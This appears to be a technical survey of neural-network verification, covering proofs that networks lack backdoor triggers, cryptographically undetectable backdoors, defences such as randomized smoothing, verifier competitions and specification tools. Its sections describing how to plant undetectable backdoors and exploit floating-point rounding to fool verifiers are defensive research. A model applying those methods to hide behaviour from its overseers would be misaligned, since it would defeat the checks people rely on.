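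Pham and Sun began with the simpler question of whether any 3 × 3 patch makes a network assign every image in a fixed set to a target class. They used 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits and the first 100 test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. Most networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the widest had 1,024 neurons per layer. They proved that no such trigger exists for 455 of 510 combinations of network and target class. One resistant image is enough to rule out a patch position, so these proofs provide little evidence about triggers that fail on a few images.

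They ran the statistical test on only six of the small networks. It ruled out triggers with a 90% success rate for all ten target classes in three networks and for nine classes in a fourth. The average time per class for these four networks ranged from 32 minutes to almost eight hours. Ruling out triggers with an 80% success rate required more samples, and many of the proofs timed out. In one clean network, the program found triggers for two classes that worked at least 80% of the time.

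The trigger search ran on 45 deliberately poisoned networks. The attack had worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact white square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average.

All these results assume a patch that replaces the same pixels in every image. A larger square can cover patches of other shapes but causes more false alarms. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes triggers that don't fit this model. A blended trigger replaces an image x with (1 − α)x + ατ, which mixes a faint pattern τ into the whole image. Pham and Sun expect to handle blending if α is known. Other triggers warp the image, and we can't always say how small that change is.

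Newer verifiers give better bounds for properties that involve several runs of a network. RACoon, from *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024), tracks dependencies between runs at every layer, while earlier tools tracked them only at the inputs. One of its target properties is robustness against a single perturbation shared by all inputs, which is close to the no-trigger property. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) propagates bounds on the differences between runs from layer to layer and checks possible counterexamples on the real network. It applies this method to global robustness, which limits how much the outputs for similar inputs may differ, but not to backdoors.

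### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) also describes a hypothetical bank that outsources the training of its loan model. The dishonest supplier sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves their loans.

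In their definition, the supplier's training procedure returns a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a nearby x′ that the model puts in the other class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm A can tell an honestly trained model h from a backdoored model h̃:

| Pr(A(h) = 1) − Pr(A(h̃) = 1) | ≤ negl(n).

Here n measures the size of the problem, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. This is a security game in which the detector receives one of the two models and guesses which it is. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result, depending on what the detector is allowed to see.

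| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector sees | Outputs for inputs of its choice | All parameters and the training data |
| Models | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine neurons), or sparse PCA is hard (ReLU neurons) |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and newer encryption methods rely on these problems being hard even for quantum computers. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern affects only a few coordinates.

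The black-box argument uses digital signatures. The supplier adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. A valid signature switches on the backdoor. Nobody without the key can produce one, so nobody else can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Accuracy tests therefore don't reveal the backdoor. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones either. But someone who reads the parameters may notice the checker, because the construction doesn't hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so a customer can't count on removing the backdoor with a little extra training.

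In the white-box result, the supplier uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the version with random Fourier features, where the hidden neurons compute cosines, the hidden weights should be drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The supplier instead draws them from a distribution that contains a secret direction but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a Gaussian. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which flips the classification. Proofs of training can rule out this attack only if they also cover how the random numbers were chosen.

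Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that an attacker without the key to the Fourier version can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Owning the key therefore gives no advantage, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

Their own construction does give the key holder a large advantage, and it works for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m, the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The key holder can produce pairs of distant inputs with almost identical outputs, which is a different failure from a flipped classification. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n). For n =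 10,000 and m = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the detector would guess correctly at most 55% of the time. This is stronger than the 2022 result in that it holds against all detectors, but cryptographers usually demand a much smaller advantage.

### How a proof of absence can coexist with an undetectable backdoor

Pham and Sun can prove that a network has no 3 × 3 trigger, while Goldwasser and colleagues can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect. Both results can hold partly because they concern different perturbation sets. The signature backdoor changes each input differently. The Fourier backdoor adds the same key to every input, but the key need not fit in a small square, and it is added to the input's values instead of replacing them. A model could therefore contain either backdoor and still be correctly certified as having no 3 × 3 trigger.

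A check could use a larger perturbation set that covers the key. If the check is sound, it can never certify a backdoored model, because the property is false for that model. If it is also efficient, it can certify hardly any honest models either, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from backdoored ones. The check would therefore be useless for models from that training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a roadblock to certifying robustness.

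This argument does not apply to a complete verifier, which may take exponential time. Undetectability is also defined for models as they grow, so it gives no definite guarantee for a network with 10 neurons per layer, where an exhaustive search may well finish. Wurm adds that his complexity result and the cryptographic one do not imply each other. His result concerns the hardest instances of the detection problem, which may be rare, while the cryptographic one concerns models that an attacker has built to be hard.

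### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer could assume that every delivered model has a backdoor and apply a simple defence such as randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over several copies of an input with random noise added. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that this neutralises backdoors triggered by changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, provided that the true function is smooth enough. But a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that requires larger changes. The supplier can also corrupt the model's answers in the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input, so that the average is wrong.

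*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) calculates the answer for a suspicious input by querying the model at random points from the normal input distribution, where an accurate model is mostly right, rather than at points near that input. Suppose the true score is 2x + 1, but the supplier has made the model return 100 at x = 5. Querying at x = 1 and x = 3 gives 3 and 7, and the straight line through those points gives the correct score of 11 at x = 5. The supplier can corrupt the model's outputs on a few inputs but doesn't know which inputs the customer will draw. The full method repeats this with many random pairs and takes the median.

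They define security by comparison with a clean model, or a distribution of clean models, that the defender would trust. The repaired output must be essentially the same as the clean one, whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. This resembles noninterference, since the supplier's hidden choices must not affect what the customer sees. This definition doesn't guarantee a correct answer on every input, because the clean model can make mistakes too.

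The guarantee has two conditions. The delivered model must be accurate on average, which the customer can test on a modest number of labelled examples. The true labels must also be close to a function of a known simple kind, and the customer usually has to assume this. The paper covers three kinds:

- For linear functions, the customer can repair one prediction at a time with no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features.
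- For polynomials, a similar method works, but errors grow quickly with the degree.
- For functions of yes-or-no features with a few large Fourier coefficients, such as shallow decision trees, the customer can construct an entire clean model.

The theorems also require a known input distribution, such as a uniform one over a convex region.

Calculating from distant points magnifies errors. In the example above, an error of 0.1 in each of the two answers can become 0.3 at x = 5. For a linear function of n features, the basic theorem guarantees an error of at most δ if the model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, so a loan score with 20 features would have to be accurate to 0.0025 almost everywhere to guarantee an error of at most 1. An improved version magnifies errors somewhat less if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The customer also has little need for a large neural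 network if the true function is nearly linear, although learning even a linear function from scratch would take labelled data that this method doesn't require.

### Language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. They also point out that even the honest models in the construction must contain obfuscated circuits, which would give a customer expecting an ordinary network reason to be suspicious. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also calls obfuscation impractical, and adds that the 2022 white-box proofs depend on weights from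 a known random distribution, which gives a detector a clear standard for comparison. The fully trained layers of a language model have no such standard, so the proofs don't carry over to them.

In practice, attackers may not need a proof that their backdoor is undetectable. The agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted did not show up in benchmark scores, although nobody has shown that they would escape every efficient detector.

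The defences do not carry over easily to language models either. The repair methods require a true function of a simple, known form, which nobody has for written text. The verifiers searched for nine-pixel triggers in networks with at most about a thousand neurons per layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and a trigger may appear anywhere in a prompt. The no-trigger property also refers to a target class, but a language model outputs a sequence of tokens, so proving that it has no trigger first requires specifying which sequences count as a success for the attacker.

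## Small changes to the input of a deployed classifier

An applicant can look for small changes to a refused application that get it approved, even if nobody has tampered with the bank's data, training or model. This attack is called evasion, and it requires access only to the input. Most research on evasion uses images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a change that a person would hardly notice.

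### A ball around one input

Local robustness at an input x requires that every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′, θ) = f(x, θ).

The property here is the evasion property from the first section, with a ball of radius ε as the perturbation set. The shape of the ball depends on how we measure distance. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.04, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean one, 0.05. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction with denominator 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to two steps.

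In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) says robustness is the most-studied correctness property of neural networks because it is generic and networks are notoriously fragile. The formula above applies unchanged to any classifier. The ℓ∞ version is also convenient to check because it gives each pixel its own interval. Meng and colleagues give a historical reason for its popularity: an early attack, the fast gradient sign method, had a parameter ε that limited the change to each pixel.

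### Bounding and splitting a small network

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Its output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

Suppose a positive output means "approve" and the attacker can choose any x in [−1, 1]. The output is always 0.5, so the decision is robust. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron in [0, 1], their difference in [−1, 1] and the output in [−0.5, 1.5]. That range includes negative numbers, so the method raises a false alarm, as it did for the toy loan model.

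Bounds that keep track of x do better. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below the line 0.5x + 0.5 and above the line ax for any slope a between 0 and 1. Using the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second shows that the output is at least

ax − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5 = (a − 0.5)x.

With a = 0 this can be as low as −0.5, but with a = 0.5 it is 0 everywhere. CROWN propagates such lines through a network, and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes. Here even the best slope proves only that the output is at least 0, which is not quite enough.

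Splitting the input range at zero proves that the output is always positive. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and the result is 0.5. If x ≥ 0, both output x and the result is x − x + 0.5, which is again 0.5. The split works because the network is linear on each side, so the two terms cancel. Plain interval arithmetic would still return [−0.5, 1.5] on the right half, and could prove the property only if that half were cut into pieces narrower than 0.5. Cutting up the input range is practical for a network with five inputs, but not for one that classifies even small colour photographs, which have 3,072 inputs each.

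Complete verifiers for ReLU networks apply the same case distinction to every neuron that needs it. Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an influential early example, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs keep failing.

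Most leading tools now use branch and bound. They first use a fast method to compute bounds for the whole ball. If those bounds don't prove the property, they split one neuron or one input range, compute new bounds for both halves, and discard any half where the bounds suffice. They repeat this until no cases are left or they find a counterexample. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the main advantage of this approach is that much or all of the work can run on a GPU.

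The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show how much this helps. Each has 300 neurons, which can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The standard test has 186 cases, each checking whether a network satisfies a property. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property holds in 139 cases. A deliberately simple tool that uses optimised linear bounds without splitting proved 54 of those 139.

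### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing, mentioned in the last section as a defence against backdoors, requires no access to the network's weights. It replaces the classifier f with a new one, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common class.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If f gives the winning class to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is above ½, then g returns that class for every input within ℓ2 distance

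R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The proof works because moving x a little also moves its cloud of noisy copies a little. The old and new clouds overlap so much that no class can gain or lose more than a known amount of probability.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier assigns the same class to all 1,000 noisy copies. Then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it assigned the same class to all of 100,000 copies, which takes a hundred times as much computation, the radius would be 1.91, about 55% larger.

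The guarantee fails with probability at most 0.1% per input, so a test on 10,000 images might include about ten wrong certificates. It also covers only g, so the bank would have to deploy g, which needs many runs per application. The method works for any classifier, however large, but the radius can seem larger than it is. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of ℓ2 length 1.23 spread evenly over all of them moves each by 0.0032, which is less than one step out of 255.

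### What the verifiers managed in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 11 teams, 13 tools and 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

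Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Most teams chose to run their tools on a cloud machine with one 24-gigabyte GPU.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

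| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Time limit for each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 80%, all counterexamples |
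| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Some of the VGG16 properties are also easier to verify because they let the attacker change only a single pixel. The percentages don't measure how many typical images are robust, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple methods could already prove robust. All these networks are tiny compared with language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025, *On the Verification of ML Systems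 and Models*).

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer. Agate gave 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and only a false proof makes a verifier unsound.

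The competition probably misses some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples the network and optimises from the most promising points. Its developer says its "holds" answers are unsound, but the competition still gave it credit for 204 of them.

ACT's claim to have proved all 200 vision transformer instances calls for similar caution. The winner proved 123. The benchmark's makers had removed nearly all images for which they could find an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. The competition thus gives little evidence for or against ACT's claim.

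Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles whose answers are known in advance, and SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that its makers hid from standard attacks. The winner gave its only wrong answer on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. The user would then have to trust only that program, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

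### How many images come with a proof

Here, a test image counts toward certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and is proven locally robust around it. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with recent methods that make networks easier to verify, and he describes them as state of the art for certified robustness. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

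| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

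Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since some of the undecided images may be robust. At a radius of 2/255, true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. These ranges overlap, so we don't know which network is more robust.

The networks are also much less accurate on ordinary images. Those trained for a radius of 8/255 classify 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well over 95% for classifiers trained without regard to certification. Few customers would accept that loss to get proofs for about a third of the images.

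For full-size ImageNet photographs, the best-known certificates come from randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an existing classifier. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they use a different distance and the guarantee is probabilistic.

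### Inputs that nobody tested

A certificate for one test image does not cover the next image that arrives. If future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, certified accuracy on the test set is a good estimate of certified accuracy on those inputs. With 10,000 test images, the estimate is within about one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time. But an attacker can pick an unusual starting point, such as an application unlike any in the bank's archive, and the estimate may not hold for such inputs.

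The bank could instead run the check on each application as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has turned x into x′ by a change of at most ε, and the bank manages to certify x′ with radius ε. The original x is within ε of x′, so both get the same class and the attack has failed. Checking every application is practical with interval bounds, but less so with a search that may take 1,000 seconds. The bank can send applications that fail the check to an employee, though an attacker could still create extra work by submitting applications that are hard to certify.

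A more ambitious answer is global robustness, which drops the fixed x:

for all x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′, θ) = f(x, θ).

No useful classifier on a continuous range of inputs satisfies this literally. If we move from an approved application to a refused one in steps smaller than ε, the class has to change at some step. Practical versions therefore require that the score the classifier gives each class changes by at most δ between neighbouring inputs. If the winning class leads every other by more than 2δ, no change within ε can alter the decision. The bank could then run the model once on each application and certify the decision if the lead exceeds 2δ.

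Proving the global property takes the most computation, since it involves two copies of the network and the whole input space. Verifiers can cover an entire input space when it has few dimensions. One VNN-COMP benchmark required safety conditions for control systems to hold in every state within given bounds. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. The networks had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. For images, most of the input space is meaningless noise. Dolcetti and colleagues mention work that verifies global robustness using generative models, which produce realistic inputs.

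### Changes that don't fit in a ball

Real attackers have no reason to keep every pixel within 2/255. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels completely, and turning the camera slightly can change nearly every pixel. A single ε makes even less sense for loan applications, because an applicant can take an extra job or close a credit card but can't change their date of birth.

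The radius ε is also hard to choose. Meng and colleagues note that a very small ε may not reflect how robust the network is. If ε is too large, the altered image may actually belong to a different class.

Robustness within the ball is a defensible minimum requirement, because an attacker with more freedom can also make these small changes. A counterexample inside the ball is therefore a security problem under most threat models, but a proof that none exists is much less informative because it doesn't cover changes outside the ball.

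A better perturbation set describes what the attacker can actually do. If a function G turns an image x and a few settings z into an altered image, the property becomes

for every z in the permitted range: f(G(x, z), θ) = f(x, θ).

When G is a neural network, a verifier can treat G and f as one larger network. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this with a generative model that shears handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 instances, proving the property for 64 of them. The proofs cover the images the generative model produces, so their relevance to real inputs depends on how realistic those images are.

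Two other benchmarks translate realistic changes back into boxes. In MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly, and the box spans the lowest to the highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The best tools solved 99 of 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The boxes also contain many images that no camera position would produce, which makes the property harder to prove than necessary.

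The safeNLP benchmark applies the same idea to text. It uses variants of each sentence that keep its meaning, made by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it. Each variant is converted into 30 numbers, and the classifier must give the same class to every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants. The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box.

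### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this gap into an attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier:

1. Darken a natural image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. A further change in brightness of less than one ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
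2. Use the verifier to find the image in the ball that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, staying inside the ball, until rounding errors tip it into another class.

Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that MIPVerify had "proved" impossible. They searched separately for each CPU and GPU implementation of the network because each rounds differently.

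VNN-COMP's 2026 rules address this by specifying a reference program that runs the network. A counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property in that program with no tolerance applied. If it falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, both tools keep their points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its results on borderline cases are reproducible but not mathematically conclusive.

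Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because the proof bounds the exact output while the customer uses the rounded one. The order of additions can change the rounded output, just as it can make retrained weights differ. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right and 1 if the subtraction comes first. An interval analysis that subtracts first returns [1, 1], while a GPU that works from left to right returns 0, which is outside that interval.

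A malicious supplier can hide a backdoor in a network by using a sum whose result depends on how the computer adds the numbers. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but differently when the deployment adds numbers in a particular order or with a particular precision. The computing environment triggers the backdoor, so the attacker needs no special input. All the verifiers the researchers tested failed to detect the backdoor, and they know of none that is sound when the order of operations varies at random.

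In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny and affect only inputs very close to a decision boundary. A developer can calculate the largest possible rounding error and require the proved margin to exceed it. This doesn't make the proof reliable if the network's supplier is malicious, because the supplier can make the error as large as necessary.

The bank can reduce the problem by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of operations, and having the verifier analyse exactly that computation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the rounded output if it follows an order known to produce the lowest or highest result. Fixing a single order makes this condition easy to meet, but the bank loses some of the speed that GPUs gain by reordering sums. Both papers also suggest using whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors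 are absent or have a known limit. The verifier must then check the converted network, since a proof about the original may not hold for it.

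## Writing a property that a verifier can read

The verifiers in the last section read two files, one for the network and one for the property. Ladner and colleagues used standard formats for both at VNN-COMP. ONNX stores a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication, and VNN-LIB expresses a property as conditions on the network's input and output numbers. A bank's requirements may be about euros and a car maker's about stop signs, so somebody has to translate them into conditions on those numbers. A verifier can't detect a mistake in the translation, because it only checks what is in the file.

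CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, automates part of this work. Users write a property once in a language close to ordinary logic, and CAISAR translates it for nine existing tools (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, *The CAISAR Platform*, 2025).

### One property in words, logic and code

Suppose we want to prove that changing every pixel of a test image by up to 8 of 255 grey levels never makes a handwritten-digit classifier score a wrong digit above the correct one.

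Developers usually rescale pixels before a network sees them. Suppose the program divides each grey level by 255, subtracts a mean of 0.5 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25. If x is a test image with pixels in [0, 1], c is its correct digit and sⱼ is the network's score for digit j, the property is

for every y in [0, 1]ⁿ with ‖y − x‖ ≤ 8/255 and every j ≠ c: s_c(z) ≥ sⱼ(z), where z = (y − 0.5) / 0.25.

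The distance is the largest change to any pixel. In WhyML, the language CAISAR uses, the property looks roughly like this, without the imports and the definitions of the two bounds:

```
let function scale (_: int) (v: t) : t = (v .- (0.5:t)) ./ (0.25:t)

goal robust:
  let nn = Model.read_model "digits.onnx" in
  let images = Dataset.read_dataset "digits.csv" in
  let eps = (0.0314:t) in
  CSV.forall_ images (fun c x ->
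    forall y. has_length y (length x) ->
      FeatureVector.valid pixel_bounds y ->
      ClassRobustVector.bounded_by_epsilon (y - x) eps ->
      let score = nn @@ (Vector.mapi y scale) in
      forall j. Label.valid label_bounds j -> j <> c ->
        score[c] .>= score[j])
```

The symbol @@ applies a network to a vector, and "mapi" applies the scaling to every pixel. Here eps is 8/255 rounded up, because rounding it down to 0.0313 would exclude a change of exactly eight levels.

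This property compares the network's answer with the label in the data file, while the local robustness property in the last section compares that answer with the network's own answer on x. If a network mistakes a particular image of a 4 for a 9, and does the same for every slightly altered version of that image, it is locally robust there but violates this property.

### Grey levels and network inputs

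Without CAISAR, a developer would typically convert the numbers by hand. A change of 8 grey levels is 0.0314 on the [0, 1] scale and about 0.125 after division by 0.25. A pixel with the value 0.6 becomes 0.4 after normalization, so its bounds in the VNN-LIB file must be about 0.275 and 0.525. A 28 × 28 image needs 1,568 such bounds, and every test image needs its own query.

If the developer forgets the last division and enters 0.0314, the verifier may well return a correct proof, but it covers changes of only two grey levels. Some ONNX files already include the scaling, so entering 0.125 for one of those makes the opposite mistake and allows changes of 32 levels. A proof would then be stronger than necessary, but a counterexample might require changes far larger than the attacker can make.

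Alberti and colleagues call this difference between the intended property and the one checked the embedding gap. It also affects the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark, where one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In the files that the verifiers read, 1,500 appears as about 3.991 because the networks use rescaled scores. An aviation expert who could judge whether 1,500 is sensible would need the conversion formula to judge 3.991.

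CAISAR's users can write that formula into the specification, as in the code above, but it has to match the one in the deployed system. If the deployed program divides by 0.3 instead of 0.25, the proof is about a different system, and CAISAR cannot detect the mismatch.

### From one specification to several verifiers

CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. It processes a specification in three steps:

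1. It loads the networks and data and evaluates everything it can compute in advance. "For every image in the file" becomes a list of separate cases, and each vector becomes a list of individual unknowns.
2. It looks for calculations that the verifiers' property format doesn't allow and moves them into a new network.
3. It writes the new network and the remaining conditions in each verifier's input format, runs the verifiers and collects their answers.

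The second step is possible because ONNX can represent arithmetic as well as neural layers. For example, a developer may want to prove that a compressed network's output never differs from the original's by more than 0.125. VNN-LIB 1.0 allows only one network per query, so CAISAR combines the two into a third network that computes nn₁(x) − nn₂(x), and the property becomes a limit on that network's output. The same method handles properties in which one network's output is another's input, and properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as the bank's income rule.

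The tools include α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum, along with general SMT solvers such as Z3. CAISAR also converts support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same internal form as neural networks, so PyRAT can verify them too. On ten images of digits, PyRAT gave the same answers as a verifier specialised for support vector machines, but took about 20 seconds per image instead of about 0.05.

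Alberti and colleagues tested the translation on ten ACAS Xu properties. They ran each one twice, once with values converted by hand and once with the conversion built into the network. The table shows how many properties each tool proved or refuted. Maraboupy is the Python version of Marabou.

| Verifier | Converted by hand | Conversion in the network |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 |
| maraboupy | 8, one of them wrong | 4, all wrong |
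| Marabou | 7 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 |

Marabou failed on every converted network because it does not support an operation that CAISAR inserts. PyRAT mostly ran out of time. CAISAR splits vectors into single numbers, whereas verifiers work fastest on large blocks of numbers. Maraboupy's errors were counterexamples to properties that actually hold, possibly caused by rounding. A user who had run only maraboupy might have believed them, so it helps to be able to run several tools on one specification. The user still has to trust CAISAR's translation, since an error there would affect every tool.

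A tool may be unable to decide a property that we can write. All the tools timed out when Alberti and colleagues asked whether two networks with five inputs agreed to within 0.125. For a property of two networks in sequence, nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour, while maraboupy reported that the property was false.

### DNNP and Vehicle

Moving part of a property into the network is an older idea than CAISAR. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a framework that adds layers to a network so that tools built only for robustness can check other properties. One such property requires the network to score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever it classifies an image as a coat. DNNV supports 13 verifiers and raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%.

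Its specification language, DNNP, is embedded in Python. In Shriver and colleagues' robustness example for small pictures of clothing, the specification divides ε by the standard deviation, 0.353. Eight grey levels would therefore become 0.089 instead of 0.125. A DNNP specification can also import the code that prepared the training data, which avoids copying errors, but a later change to that code can change the property without anyone editing the specification. WhyML is stricter, with types that catch some mistakes before a verifier runs.

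Vehicle's *Specification language* documentation describes a third language, also meant for stating properties of networks clearly and concisely. Vehicle supports fewer verifiers than CAISAR. For example, CAISAR supports α,β-CROWN, but Vehicle's developers rejected it in April 2023 because of its limited compatibility and lack of versioned releases, according to Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* page.

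### VNN-LIB 2.0

Alberti and colleagues compared CAISAR with the first version of VNN-LIB. Matthew Daggitt announced the current version, 2.0, in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). Version 2.0 removes several of the limits that CAISAR works around.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the grammar and the exact meaning of every query, and formalises both in the proof assistant Agda. A query can now involve several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and values from hidden layers.

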